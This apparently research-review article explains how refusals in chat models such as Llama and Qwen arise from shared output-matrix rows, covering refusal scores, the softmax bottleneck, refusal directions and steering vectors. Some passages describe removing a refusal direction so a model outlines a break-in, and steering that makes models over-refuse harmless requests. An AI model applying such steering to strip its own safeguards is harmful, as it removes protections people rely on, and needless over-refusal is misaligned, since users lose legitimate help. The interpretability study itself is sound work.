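# How shared output representations couple refusal behavior with unrelated tokens

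## How does a language model produce a refusal, token by token?

Developers train chat models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma to decline some requests, usually those that could help someone do harm. A typical refusal is "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The model generates this reply the same way it generates any other text, by using a single list of numbers to score every word in its vocabulary. The scores for "sorry" and "cannot" therefore come from the same numbers as the scores for thousands of words unrelated to refusing. Whether this sharing links refusals to unrelated content strongly enough to matter depends on how a model gets from a prompt to its next word.

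### From hidden state to next token

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token of the prompt enters as a vector of d numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as adding to a running total. The hidden state h is the total at the last position of the prompt after the final layer. The prompt can affect the choice of the next token only through the d numbers in h.

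The last step is a multiplication. The model holds an output matrix W with one row per token in its vocabulary, and each row has d numbers, like h. (Papers also call W the unembedding matrix or the LM head.) To score a token t, the model multiplies its row wₜ with h entry by entry and adds up the products. The resulting dot product is the token's logit. A function called softmax then turns logits into probabilities, which *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gives in its standard form:

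P(t) = exp(wₜ · h) / Σᵤ exp(wᵤ · h)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. A token's probability can fall even when its own logit stays the same, because another token's logit rose. As an example, let h be (2, 1) in a made-up model with two dimensions and three tokens.

| Token | Token row | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | (1.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | 77% |
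| "Here" | (0.5, 1) | 2.0 | 17% |
| "violin" | (1, −1) | 1.0 | 6% |

Real models are far more crowded. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 hidden dimensions and 128,256 tokens, or about 31 tokens per dimension. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) closely studies Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model with 2,048 dimensions and about 152,000 tokens, or roughly 74 per dimension. At most 4,096 rows can be mutually perpendicular in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so most token rows must overlap with others to some degree. Qwen3-1.7B also has tied embeddings, meaning that it uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens.

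### A refusal is a chain of ordinary tokens

Once it has the probabilities, the model either picks the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random in proportion to its probability. It appends that token to the text and runs again. In Llama-3.2-3B, the phrase "I can't" takes three passes. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) gives the token numbers as 40, 649 and then either 956 or 1431, depending on which apostrophe the model writes. Token 40 is "I", which also begins "I'm happy to help!" The probability of the phrase is the product of the probabilities at each step.

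Because tokens are drawn at random, a model can refuse a question on one run and answer it on the next. When Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, asked Llama-3.1-8B each question from a benchmark of hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge ten times, they had to sort the questions by how many runs ended in refusal. They also followed the refusal inside the model with a variant of the logit lens, a technique that applies the output matrix to a vector from a middle layer to show which tokens that vector already favors. Their variant adds a learned correction for each layer. Much of the computation behind a refusal happens before the output matrix produces its first word. The probability of "I" began to climb around layer 11, kept rising over many layers, and climbed higher on questions the model mostly refused than on questions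 it never refused.

A model's refusals tend to start alike. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, use this to detect a refusal after a few tokens by checking the start of a reply against a list of known refusal openings, some of them collected from the model in question. Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025), in *SDialog*, averaged Llama-3-8B's probabilities for the first token of a reply over a set of harmful requests and found "I" at 0.95. Over harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", at only 0.26, since helpful answers can start in many ways.

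"I" also opens some harmless answers, though how many depends on what people ask. In the runs by Epifantsev and colleagues, it opened 99.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and 1.7% of its other replies, most of which started with words like "The" or "To". Because non-refusals were nearly nine times as common as refusals, that 1.7% amounts to about 560 replies, or some 13% of all replies that began with "I". Those replies were to factual exam questions, and "I" will open many more harmless replies when users ask a chatbot how it is doing or request a story in the first person.

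A refusal opener does not determine the rest of the reply. Kazei tested this on factual questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly. The model's refusals of such questions are statements of ignorance that usually start "As of my knowledge cutoff". When Kazei forced the model to begin with a refusal opener and let it continue freely, only about one in three replies was a refusal. The rest gave an answer. The experiment used 30 questions and concerns ignorance, so the rate may well differ for dangerous requests. Something similar does happen with those requests, though. Arditi and colleagues print a reply from a model they had altered to stop it refusing, and it starts with a statement that the model cannot provide scripts for illegal activities, then outlines a break-in.

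### Scoring refusal from its opening words

Generating thousands of full replies and judging each one is slow, so many experiments read the refusal off the first step. For each model family, Arditi and colleagues chose a small set of tokens that usually begin its refusals: "I" for Llama and Gemma, "I" and "As" for Qwen. They add up the probabilities of those tokens and take the log-odds:

refusal score = log( P / (1 − P) )

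The score is zero when the model has a 50% chance of starting its reply with one of these tokens, and positive when the chance is higher. Computing it takes one pass through the model per prompt. For finished replies, the same researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of twelve phrases, such as "I apologize" and "I am unable to".

A longer opener ought to be more specific. Habibi and colleagues scored refusal as the log-probability of "I can't" and compared it with labels for 11,000 full replies by Llama-3.2-3B, of which 32% were refusals. The phrase accounted for about 88% of the refusals. On a balanced sample, the score separated refused prompts from answered ones with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.764. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing gives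 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. At 0.764, nearly one pair in four is ranked the wrong way round.

A result of 0.764 is mediocre for a phrase that opens almost nine refusals in ten. Habibi and colleagues also fitted a simple linear model to these log-probabilities, and the cut-off between refusal and compliance fell near −28, a probability below one in a trillion. They take this to mean that the log-probabilities are low even on prompts the model refuses, but it is hard to see how a model could regularly write a phrase if it assigns it such a low probability. Some of the weakness may therefore come from how they read out the score, and 0.764 is probably a poor guide to opener scores in general.

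The much cleaner figures from Epifantsev and colleagues have the opposite problem, because their labels overlap with the test. They identified refusals by searching replies for phrases like "I cannot" and "I can't", then found that nearly all of these refusals start with "I". Habibi and colleagues used a harder test. Their labels came from a language model and human reviewers applying a rubric that also counts replies that redirect the user or decline only part of the request.

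A measure of refusal can cover more wordings by summing the probabilities of many openers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing needless refusals, does this with a list that includes "Sorry", "My apologies" and "I cannot fulfill this request". The sum counts replies that start with "I cannot fulfill this request" twice, because "I cannot" is also on the list. It can also count replies that aren't refusals, because the list includes "No,", which can begin an honest answer.

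A list of refusal openers misses any refusal that doesn't start with one. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies refusals by how they word the denial, includes some replies that open with a substantive preamble before the first refusing phrase and others that never contain such a phrase, so the reader must infer that no help is coming. An opener score counts both as compliance. It works best on the stock refusals of a single model whose habits the researcher has already checked, and much less well for comparing models or tracking one whose wording changes during training.

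### The refusal direction and over-refusal

Another approach is to look for refusal in the vector itself. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, averaged the vectors at a given layer and position within each group, and subtracted one average from the other to get the refusal direction. Epifantsev and colleagues built theirs from prompts the model refused and prompts it did not. This fits the name better, since a model may answer a harmful prompt or refuse a harmless one. Steering means adding a chosen vector to the hidden state, or removing one from it, while the model runs. With the refusal direction added, Gemma 7B responded to a request for three health benefits of yoga by warning that yoga can be dangerous.

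Arditi and colleagues started with a candidate refusal direction for every layer and position, then discarded all candidates from the last fifth of the layers. A direction that late in the network may be little more than the output matrix's row for "I" or "As". Removing it would stop the model from writing those words but reveal nothing about the decision behind them. The refusal direction in most of this literature is therefore a mid-network vector, with several layers of computation between it and the output matrix.

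Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a programmer might ask how to kill a Python process and get a lecture about violence instead of an answer. In the labeled replies that Habibi and colleagues collected, Llama-3.2-3B refused 1.2% of harmless prompts and answered 37.3% of harmful ones. Most of the harmless prompts were everyday instructions, so the low refusal rate is weak evidence of how often the model refuses harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as the Python question.

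### Three kinds of coupling

Two scores are coupled when changing one also changes the other because they share parameters or dimensions. For refusals, this covers separate claims about what a model can express, what changes when someone steers it, and what changes when someone trains it. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. For example, a model might be able to express exactly the right probabilities and still have its outputs change abruptly when a researcher adds a vector to its hidden state.

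The output layer limits which probabilities a model can express. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) describes a table of logits with one row per context and one column per token. The table's rank is at most d, so every row is a blend of the same d patterns, however many tokens there are. This puts some combinations of probabilities out of reach, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck. Suppose the ideal next step for a borderline request is an even split between "I", to begin a refusal, and "Here", to begin helping. If the output matrix's row for "violin" lay exactly halfway between the rows for those two words, its logit would always be the average of theirs. Whenever "I" and "Here" tied, "violin" would tie with them and take as much probability as either. Real rows need not be arranged this way, and whether they are depends on the particular matrix.

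Steering adds a vector v to the hidden state h. This changes the logit of each token t by wₜ · v, so it affects every token whose row overlaps with v. In the two-dimensional model above, suppose a researcher wants more refusals and adds (1, 0) to h. The logit of "I" rises from 3.5 to 5.0, and its probability from 77% to 88%. The logit of "violin" also rises, from 1.0 to 2.0, although the word is unrelated to refusal. Its probability drops from about 6% to 4% because the logit of "I" rose more, but its odds relative to "Here" rise from 0.37 to 0.61. Researchers who report that an unrelated word "went up" therefore need to specify whether they mean its logit, its probability, or its odds relative to another token. In a real model, wₜ · v only approximates the change in logit, because the network rescales the hidden state before computing logits, and a vector added at an earlier layer first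 passes through all the later ones.

Training leaves a lasting change in the weights. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to answer a question about pipe bombs with "I can't". One training step of size η on the first token changes each row of the output matrix by

Δwₜ = η (yₜ − P(t)) h

where yₜ is 1 for the token the developer wants, here "I", and 0 for every other token. The row for "I" moves toward the hidden state of the bomb question. Now a second user asks about pressure cookers, and the model computes a hidden state h′. The logit of "I" on that prompt has changed by η (1 − P("I")) (h · h′), so the more the two hidden states overlap, the more of the lesson carries over to the cook. Training also alters the layers that compute h and h′ in the first place, so the output matrix is only one of the routes by which a refusal learned on one prompt can reach another.

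## Does a small hidden state force refusals to share probability with unrelated words?

The shape of the output matrix limits what a model can express, even before anyone steers the model or trains it to refuse. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) stated this limit as a theorem in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. For refusals, the limit is much weaker than a ratio of 31 tokens per dimension would suggest.

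### Why d numbers cannot set every score

Each column of the output matrix holds one number for every token in the vocabulary. To get the logits for a prompt, the model in effect multiplies each column by the matching entry of h and adds up the d results. In the earlier model with only "I", "Here" and "violin", the columns are (1.5, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 1, −1), so the hidden state (2, 1) gives

2 × (1.5, 0.5, 1) + 1 × (0.5, 1, −1) = (3.5, 2, 1)

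Another prompt changes the multipliers 2 and 1 but uses the same two columns. A real model has d such columns, and these shared patterns keep the rank of its logit table at or below d. To get log-probabilities, softmax subtracts the same number from every logit in a row. That adds one more shared pattern, so the rank of the log-probability table is at most d + 1.

Yang and colleagues compared this with the rank of a table A, which has a row for each context, a column for each token, and the logarithm of the token's true probability in each cell. They assume a finite set of contexts and no true probability of exactly zero. If d is smaller than rank(A) − 1, the model's probabilities are wrong for at least one context, whatever its weights. More layers don't help, because the result holds even if the layers below the output matrix can compute any function.

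The rank of A is still an empirical question. Yang and colleagues could not prove that it is high for natural language, but they gave reasons to expect it. The next word depends on context in very specific ways. For example, "north" often precedes "Korea" in an article on international politics but hardly ever in a textbook on US domestic history. They also built a model that avoids the limit by computing several softmax distributions and averaging the probabilities. On Penn Treebank, a standard test set, it lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. This is decent evidence that the limit hurt the recurrent networks of 2017, which had a few hundred dimensions, but weaker evidence about models with several thousand.

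In Llama-3-8B, a probability distribution over all 128,256 tokens has 128,255 free numbers, since the last probability follows from the others. The hidden state has only 4,096, so the logits must satisfy the same 124,159 equations on every prompt. Whether these equations affect refusals depends on which tokens, and how many, appear together in an equation.

### Four words in a parallelogram

An equation restricts a model most when it involves only a few words. Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, explain geometrically that one hidden state cannot be close to the rows of all the likely next words if the rows of other words lie between them. In the simplest case, one row is exactly halfway between two others, but four words can cause the same problem even when no three of their rows lie on a line. Suppose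 a model uses one dimension for meaning and another for capitalization.

| Token | Token row | Probability when h = (0, 1.95) | A distribution no h can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | (1, 1) | 49% | 49% |
| "Sure" | (−1, 1) | 49% | 1% |
| "sorry" | (1, −1) | 1% | 1% |
| "sure" | (−1, −1) | 1% | 49% |

The four rows are the corners of a parallelogram (here a square), so

row(Sorry) + row(sure) = row(sorry) + row(Sure)

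Taking the dot product of both sides with h gives the same equation for the logits, whatever h is. Softmax turns sums of logits into products of probabilities, so it follows that

P(Sorry) × P(sure) = P(sorry) × P(Sure)

No hidden state can produce the distribution in the last column, because 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24, would have to equal 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. If the model gives "Sorry" and "sure" the same probability, neither can get more than 25%, because the other two words together must get at least as much as "Sorry" and "sure" together.

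A chat model has no obvious use for the impossible distribution. At the start of a reply it needs to choose between a capitalized refusal and a capitalized agreement, and h = (0, 1.95) splits the probability between those two. This lack of use may be fairly typical, because parallelograms come from regularities such as capitalization or plural endings, and contexts that break them are probably uncommon.

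Real rows also form parallelograms only approximately. If the two sums of rows differ by a small vector e, the distribution that exact parallelograms rule out becomes possible when h · e reaches about 7.8 (the logarithm of 0.24 divided by 0.0001). The shorter e is, the longer h must be, so in a trained model the constraint usually makes the distribution require a long h rather than ruling it out.

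These collisions are less common than two-dimensional examples make them look. In d dimensions, if the rows have no special arrangement, the smallest group of tokens that must satisfy an equation of this kind contains d + 2 tokens. That is four tokens in two dimensions and 4,098 in Llama-3-8B. A constraint on only a few words therefore requires some regularity or coincidence in the matrix.

Chang and McCallum do argue that the limit matters in practice. They designed an output layer with several "facets" and report a two-fold improvement over the mixture of softmaxes in the perplexity of GPT-2 and BERT, two earlier language models. They measured perplexity on ordinary text, where many different words can often come next. The first word of a refusal is a much easier case. On the harmful requests that Burdisso and colleagues used, Llama-3-8B put 95% of its probability on "I", so the output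 layer only had to make one token dominant rather than balance several.

### Any token can come first, at least on paper

A two-dimensional hidden state is enough to make any token the most likely, even in a vocabulary of 128,256. If the token rows are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, each token's logit is the length of the hidden state h times the cosine of the angle between h and that token's row. The token "I" therefore has the highest logit when h points along its row. At length zero, all tokens are equally likely, and as h gets longer in that direction, the probability of "I" rises continuously toward 100%. Godey and Artzi prove more generally that with two or more dimensions, a model can give the most likely token its correct probability to any desired precision. In principle, then, the bottleneck need not change the output of a model that always writes the most likely token.

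The construction doesn't work in practice. With 128,256 tokens on the circle, the angle between neighbors is about 0.00005 radians, and their logits differ by only 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ per unit length of h. To give "I" a probability of 99%, h would need a length of about 4.4 billion. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers carry only about seven significant digits, so a computer would round the neighboring logits to the same value. Real networks also rescale the hidden state before scoring, which limits its length.

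The circle's second weakness matters more for borderline requests. In two dimensions, a model can put nearly all its probability on any single token, but two tokens can tie for first place only if they are neighbors. If "I" and "Here" were a quarter of the way around from each other, an h that scored them equally would point between them and give higher scores to the 32,000 or so tokens on that arc.

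Training may also never find a solution that exists. Godey and Artzi tested this with an artificial language in which every text is a single symbol repeated. They trained a small transformer with 576 dimensions on versions with 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. By the circle argument, two dimensions would be enough. With 16,384 symbols, a sample from the trained model repeated its symbol correctly. With 32,768, the sample drifted into other symbols, and as the vocabulary grew further, none of the learning rates they tried let the model learn the pattern properly. They attribute this to the loss of training signal at the output layer. However, each symbol in the largest version appeared only about 300 times in training, far less often than "I" appears in a chat model's training data.

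In the high-dimensional matrices that models use, a few tokens might never be able to rank first. This happens when a token's row is an average of other rows, because its logit then cannot exceed the largest of theirs. Godey and Artzi, discussing earlier work, note that such problems are rare in trained models. Researchers who checked 7 language models and 143 translation models found such tokens in only 13, all of them translation models, and the tokens were noisy and infrequent. Models already choose refusal tokens in many replies, so those tokens can rank first.

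### How many tokens can a hidden state control?

For a reply to a borderline request, the ideal distribution over the first word might give some probability to "I", "Sorry", "Here", "The" and several dozen others. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) study how many of the top probabilities a model can get right when the remaining probability can be spread in any way. They prove that even a random output matrix can get a fairly large number right, and they support the result with tests on random and trained matrices.

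*Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, a blog post about very small networks, considers an output matrix of random Gaussian numbers (numbers drawn from a bell curve) and m tokens picked at random. A direct formula gives a hidden state h for which all m tokens have the same logit. The main step is to show that, with high probability, every other token has a lower logit. Lengthening h then widens the gap until each of the m tokens has a probability close to 1/m. The proof relies on some simplifying assumptions, but the post reports that the method works when tried.

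Back-of-the-envelope arithmetic, separate from the bounds that Basri and Jacobs prove, shows how m depends on d and on the vocabulary size V. Let each entry of the matrix have variance 1, and take the shortest h that gives all m chosen tokens a logit of c. Its squared length is about c²m / (d − m). The other rows have no relation to this h, so their logits scatter around zero with a standard deviation equal to its length. The largest of V such logits is about √(2 ln V) standard deviations above zero. The chosen tokens stay ahead as long as

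m < d / (1 + 2 ln V)

This gives about 167 tokens for the dimensions of Llama-3-8B and about 82 for those of Qwen3-1.7B. The number grows in proportion to d but shrinks very slowly as the vocabulary grows. Doubling Llama's vocabulary would only lower it from 167 to 158, so tokens per dimension is a misleading measure of crowding.

We can use the same arithmetic to estimate how much probability would spill from a refusal onto unrelated words. Suppose the model should split 99% of the probability equally between "I" and "Here" and leave 1% for everything else. In a random matrix with Llama's dimensions, the two openers each need a logit of about 15.7. The other 128,254 logits scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.35. The unrelated token that overlaps most with h gets a probability of roughly one in three million, compared with an average of one in thirteen million for the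 rest. So the small hidden state does force some sharing, but far too little for a user to notice.

Trained rows are not random. Words with related meanings or uses tend to have overlapping rows, so "sorry" could take more from "Sorry" than this estimate allows. This is why Basri and Jacobs' tests on trained matrices matter. Basri and Jacobs also prove upper limits on how many probabilities any trained matrix can specify. Simple counting gives one such limit. The odds among m tokens consist of m − 1 numbers, so d dimensions can set them freely for at most d + 1 tokens. For Llama-3-8B, that limit is 4,097 tokens, well above the number of sensible ways to begin an answer.

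Basri and Jacobs doubt, based on their results, that the bottleneck significantly limits language models. *Copy-Paste Language Models*, published later the same year, cites their paper among those showing that the bottleneck partly limits expressivity in practice. Both descriptions can be true of the full distribution, but Basri and Jacobs' result for the most likely tokens supports their doubt.

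It is less clear how a network would find the right hidden state. The formula in the proof requires inverting a different matrix for every set of tokens, and *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* expresses doubt that trained networks do anything like this. The post describes a tiny network trained to give equal probability to every token in whatever set it received. The network learned a sparse pattern of on and off entries for each token. It merged the patterns of the tokens it received and gave a high score to any token whose whole pattern fit inside the merged one.

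This closely resembles a Bloom filter, a data structure for checking set membership that never misses a member but occasionally reports a non-member as one. The network made the same kind of mistake. Sometimes the merged pattern also covered the pattern of an unrelated token, which then got about the same share of probability as the requested tokens. Tokens whose patterns were covered except for one entry got a smaller share. If a chat model worked this way, an unrelated word could sometimes become a likely first word of a refusal. But the author stresses that there is no evidence that large models use Bloom filters, and anyone reading sampled refusals would quickly notice replies that began with a random word.

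### A test on real text

Yang and colleagues' argument that the bottleneck is serious depends on natural language having high rank. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested this on the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. Izzo took about 84,000 strings from the Pile, counted which tokens followed each one, and sought the best possible approximation of these counts with rank 2,560, the hidden dimension of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. An optimizer freely adjusted a separate vector of 2,560 numbers for each string and each token. No transformer had to compute the string vectors, so any remaining error came from the limited rank or from imperfect optimization.

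Izzo measured the error as total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. The rank-2,560 fit came far closer to the real frequencies than any of the trained models, even the largest one, which has 12 billion parameters. The trained models therefore have other sources of error and would still miss the real frequencies by a wide margin without the bottleneck. Izzo concludes that the high-rank hypothesis does not hold for this sample.

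This is the best direct evidence against a severe bottleneck, but the task was easier than the one a model faces in training. Pythia models make about 300 billion predictions during training, and Izzo leaves open whether the low rank would persist with many more strings. The 84,000 strings ranged from ones that appear once or twice in the Pile to ones that appear millions of times, with about 254 billion occurrences in total. Many of the distributions also put nearly all their probability on one token. The median entropy was 0.24 nats, about that of a 93–7 split between two tokens, and the circle argument shows that a single dominant token can be represented in few dimensions.

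The choice of error measure matters even more. If a model gives a token a probability of one in a million when the true probability is one in a billion, the total variation distance barely changes. In Yang and colleagues' table of logarithms, that thousandfold error is as large as the difference between 0.1% and 100%. Izzo's result and theirs can both be true, because a low-rank table can fit the likely words very well and still get the logarithms of rare ones badly wrong.

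Izzo also found that trained models do poorly when the next token is truly uncertain. Among strings that occurred at least 10,000 times, the correlation between the entropy of the real distribution and the 12-billion-parameter model's error was 0.81. The text `@Expose private String`, from computer code, appears 14,151 times in the Pile with many different continuations, and the model's distribution was 0.79 away from the real one. Similar errors might occur on a request that a model ought to refuse about half the time, since the next token there is also uncertain. However, the Pythia models have no chat training, and nobody tested them on refusals. A table of the same rank could fit the sample much better, so the training process and the layers that compute h are more likely causes of the models' errors than the rank is.

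### Whole replies also have low approximate rank

The bottleneck theorem covers one token at a time, but a refusal is a whole reply. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2026) extends the table of logits to longer stretches of text. Each row is a history, such as a prompt, and each block of columns is a future, a piece of text that might follow. The cells in a block hold the logits for the next token after the history and that future. A row that covers enough futures contains everything needed to calculate the probability of a complete reply such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

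The output matrix alone does not make this larger table low-rank. A single block has rank at most d, but the model reaches a different hidden state after each future, so a thousand blocks could have a combined rank of up to 1,000d, given enough histories. Golowich and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 histories and as many futures, mostly from Wikipedia text in the experiments they feature, and kept the 50 likeliest tokens after each future. They measured the table's singular values, which show how much each successive pattern contributes to it. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i⁻⁰·⁵³⁶. The values decayed more slowly in an untrained 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, with an exponent of −0.374, so the low-rank structure emerges during training.

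Golowich and colleagues emphasize that 0.536 is above one half. Above that threshold, a fixed rank is enough for a given accuracy however large the table grows, while below it the required rank grows with the table. But 0.536 is so close to the threshold that, if the same decay continued forever, a fit capturing 90% of the table's squared size would need a rank in the trillions. The measurements on finite tables are more informative. As the approximation's rank rose from 5 to 500, the average error in the predicted distributions fell steadily, along similar curves for tables of different sizes.

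Low rank also links prompts to each other. Golowich and colleagues approximated the row for one history as a weighted sum of rows for unrelated histories, some of them nonsense, and used the same weights to generate a continuation. The result was coherent, and its summed divergence from the final billion-parameter OLMo model was 4.95, compared with 6.55 for an earlier checkpoint of that model.

This means that a model's probability for a whole reply may be roughly a dot product between one vector for the prompt and another for the reply. The vectors for a refusal and an unrelated reply could then overlap, just as two token rows do. But researchers only observed the low rank of this larger table in trained models. The architecture does not impose it, so it cannot force a refusal to share probability with anything. The approximation is also an average over mostly encyclopedic text. Refusals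 are rare in such text, so a low-rank fit could miss them entirely with little effect on the average.

### The constraint is in the tail

The bottleneck does restrict the probabilities of tokens that the model almost never writes. A hidden state with a larger norm can make their total probability very small, but 4,096 numbers cannot set 128,000 small probabilities independently. Suppose a developer wants the reply to a dangerous request to begin with "I" 99.99% of the time, and also wants "Here" to be a thousand times less likely than "violin". The first goal is easy to meet, but the second may conflict with goals for other rare words, or with what the same rows of the output matrix must do on other prompts.

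Most errors of this kind never reach the user, because many systems discard all tokens below some probability threshold before drawing the next one. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) justifies this practice mathematically by proving that if the errors in the log-probabilities are small enough, any token above the threshold has a true probability greater than zero. But if the model ranks a bad token above a good one, any threshold that removes the bad token also removes the good one. The paper also proves that the output matrix contains enough information to identify which tokens may have errors due to the bottleneck, whatever their rank.

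Without a cutoff, tail errors can matter at scale. If a reply has a one-in-a-million chance of starting with "Here" instead of a refusal, that will happen about a thousand times in a billion requests. A developer can lower that chance despite the bottleneck, since a model can lower the probabilities of all the alternatives to "I" together. But the bottleneck limits the developer's control over which alternatives remain slightly more likely than the rest. This allows entangled tokens, which are unrelated words whose small probabilities rise and fall together.

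## Which other tokens move when refusal is pushed up?

Despite the bottleneck, a model can put nearly all its probability on a refusal opener. But a steering vector that raises the opener's score can also change the scores of unrelated words.

### The push rule

As in the earlier example with "violin", adding a vector v to the final hidden state changes each token's logit by wₜ · v, whatever h was. The change in probability does depend on h, because softmax multiplies each old probability by exp(wₜ · v) and then rescales:

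P′(t) = P(t) exp(wₜ · v) / Σᵤ P(u) exp(wᵤ · v)

The denominator is the average of these factors, weighted by the old probabilities, so a token gains probability only if its factor is above that average.

Suppose a model has two dimensions, four tokens and a hidden state of (0, 0), so each token starts with a probability of 25%. The table compares two pushes toward "Sorry".

| Token | Token row | Logit change from (2, 0) | New probability | Logit change from (2, −1.5) | New probability |
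|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | (1, 0) | +2.0 | 67% | +2.0 | 86% |
| "maple" | (0.6, 0.8) | +1.2 | 30% | 0 | 12% |
| "Here" | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.6 | 2% | −2.5 | 1% |
| "Sure" | (−1, 0) | −2.0 | 1% | −2.0 | 2% |

The word "maple" has nothing to do with apologies, but its row in the output matrix points partly the same way as the row for "Sorry", so pushing straight along the "Sorry" row makes "maple" more likely as well. The second push raises the logit of "Sorry" by the same amount, but its second component cancels the overlap with "maple" (0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0). This push is also longer and lowers "Here" further. Whether "maple" rises with "Sorry" therefore depends on both the output matrix and the direction of the push, so testing one direction can't show that the two words always move together.

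The effect of a push on a token's probability also depends on the probabilities before the push. If the researcher applies the first push twice, the logit of "maple" rises by 1.2 each time, but its probability rises from 25% to 30% and then falls to 17%. It falls because "Sorry" already holds most of the probability by the second push, which raises the probability-weighted average logit increase above 1.2.

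### How many words can a push leave alone?

To keep a token's logit fixed, v must be perpendicular to that token's row, which puts one equation on the d numbers in v. If the rows have no special arrangement, a push can satisfy at most d − 1 such equations and still raise "Sorry". (It can include one more token if the logits being held may all shift by the same amount, since that leaves those tokens' probabilities relative to each other unchanged.) In two dimensions, keeping "maple" fixed confines v to a single line, so "Here" has to move. In Llama-3-8B, a push can keep at most about 4,095 of the other 128,255 logits fixed.

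Raising the logit of a refusal token need not move other logits much. If the rows of Llama's output matrix all had length 1 and pointed in random directions, a push along the row for "Sorry" that raised its logit by 2 would typically change another token's logit by about 0.03. The most affected of the 128,000 tokens would rise by about 0.15, improving its odds against an unaffected token by 16%. Keeping 2,048 chosen logits exactly fixed would require a push 1.4 times as long. Fixing 4,000 would require one 6.5 times as long, which would also move the unprotected tokens 6.5 times as far. Side effects in a random matrix are therefore small unless the researcher tries to protect almost as many tokens as there are dimensions, so large ones would have to come from patterns that training puts into the rows.

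### What the final normalization changes

Real models rescale the hidden state before they score tokens. Llama and Qwen models divide it by its root mean square and multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) holds the divisor at its value before the push and folds the learned weights into the token rows. With these two adjustments, each logit again changes by a dot product.

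The learned weights can be very uneven. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports stored weights from about −1.1 to 81.5 in a Gemma-2 model, which adds 1 to each before multiplying. The paper therefore treats a logit lens that skips this multiplication as incorrect. Such a lens would give equal weight to coordinates that the model multiplies by more than 80 and coordinates that it multiplies by almost zero.

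A large push also changes the divisor used in normalization. If v is as long as the hidden state and at right angles to it, their sum is about 1.4 times as long as the original state, so normalization shrinks that state's contribution to every logit by 29%. For tokens whose rows have no overlap with v, a logit of 10 can then fall to about 7, and a logit of −10 can rise to about −7. As the push grows, the logits approach limits that depend only on the direction of v.

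### What a refusal direction favors in Qwen3-1.7B

The push rule lets a researcher rank the whole vocabulary by how much a given direction favors each token. Kazei did this for Qwen3-1.7B, using 147 questions that the model refused and 402 that it answered wrongly. Kazei trained a linear classifier on the final hidden state to distinguish the two groups, then applied the logit lens to the direction in which the classifier's refusal score rises fastest. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as", including variants in capitalization and spacing and the Chinese 作为 and 作为一个 ("as" and "as a"). The eleventh was "there", the model's second most common way to begin a refusal.

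This happens because nearly all of these refusals start with "As of my knowledge cutoff". A single matrix multiplication turns the final hidden state into scores for the first word, so a classifier can detect a coming refusal by detecting that the first word will be "As". The forms of "as" probably have overlapping rows in the unembedding matrix because they appear in similar contexts, so a direction that favors one also favors the others.

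The scores were 19.2 for "as", 17.7 for 作为一个 and 14.2 for "there". Only the gaps between scores affect probabilities. A very strong push in this direction would make "as" about 5 times as likely as 作为一个 and about 160 times as likely as "there". Pushing the model toward an English refusal thus also raises Chinese words with the same meaning. The tokens at the opposite end of the ranking were mostly rare and had no common theme, which makes sense because a wrong answer can begin with almost any name.

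The list depends on how the direction is found. When Kazei subtracted the average state before wrong answers from the average state before refusals, only "as" itself remained from the classifier's top ten, and words such as "current", "currently" and "present" joined it. All 147 refusals were to questions about events after the model's training data ends, so the difference in averages also picked up the topic of the questions. Safety researchers usually build refusal directions by this subtraction. If their harmful and harmless prompts differ in topic, the direction may push up topic words that have no role in refusing.

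Kazei then tested whether pushing along the classifier's direction has the effect the token list predicts. The test used a version of the direction built only from questions about recent events, applied to 30 such questions that the model had answered wrongly. Without a push, 10% of the replies began with a refusal opener. A push about 0.3 times as long as the model's own vector raised this to 50%, and one about 0.9 times as long raised it to 97%. Pushes of the same lengths in three random directions, or along a classifier trained on shuffled labels, never raised the share above 40%. The direction clearly matters, but a large push in any direction can change the first word to some extent.

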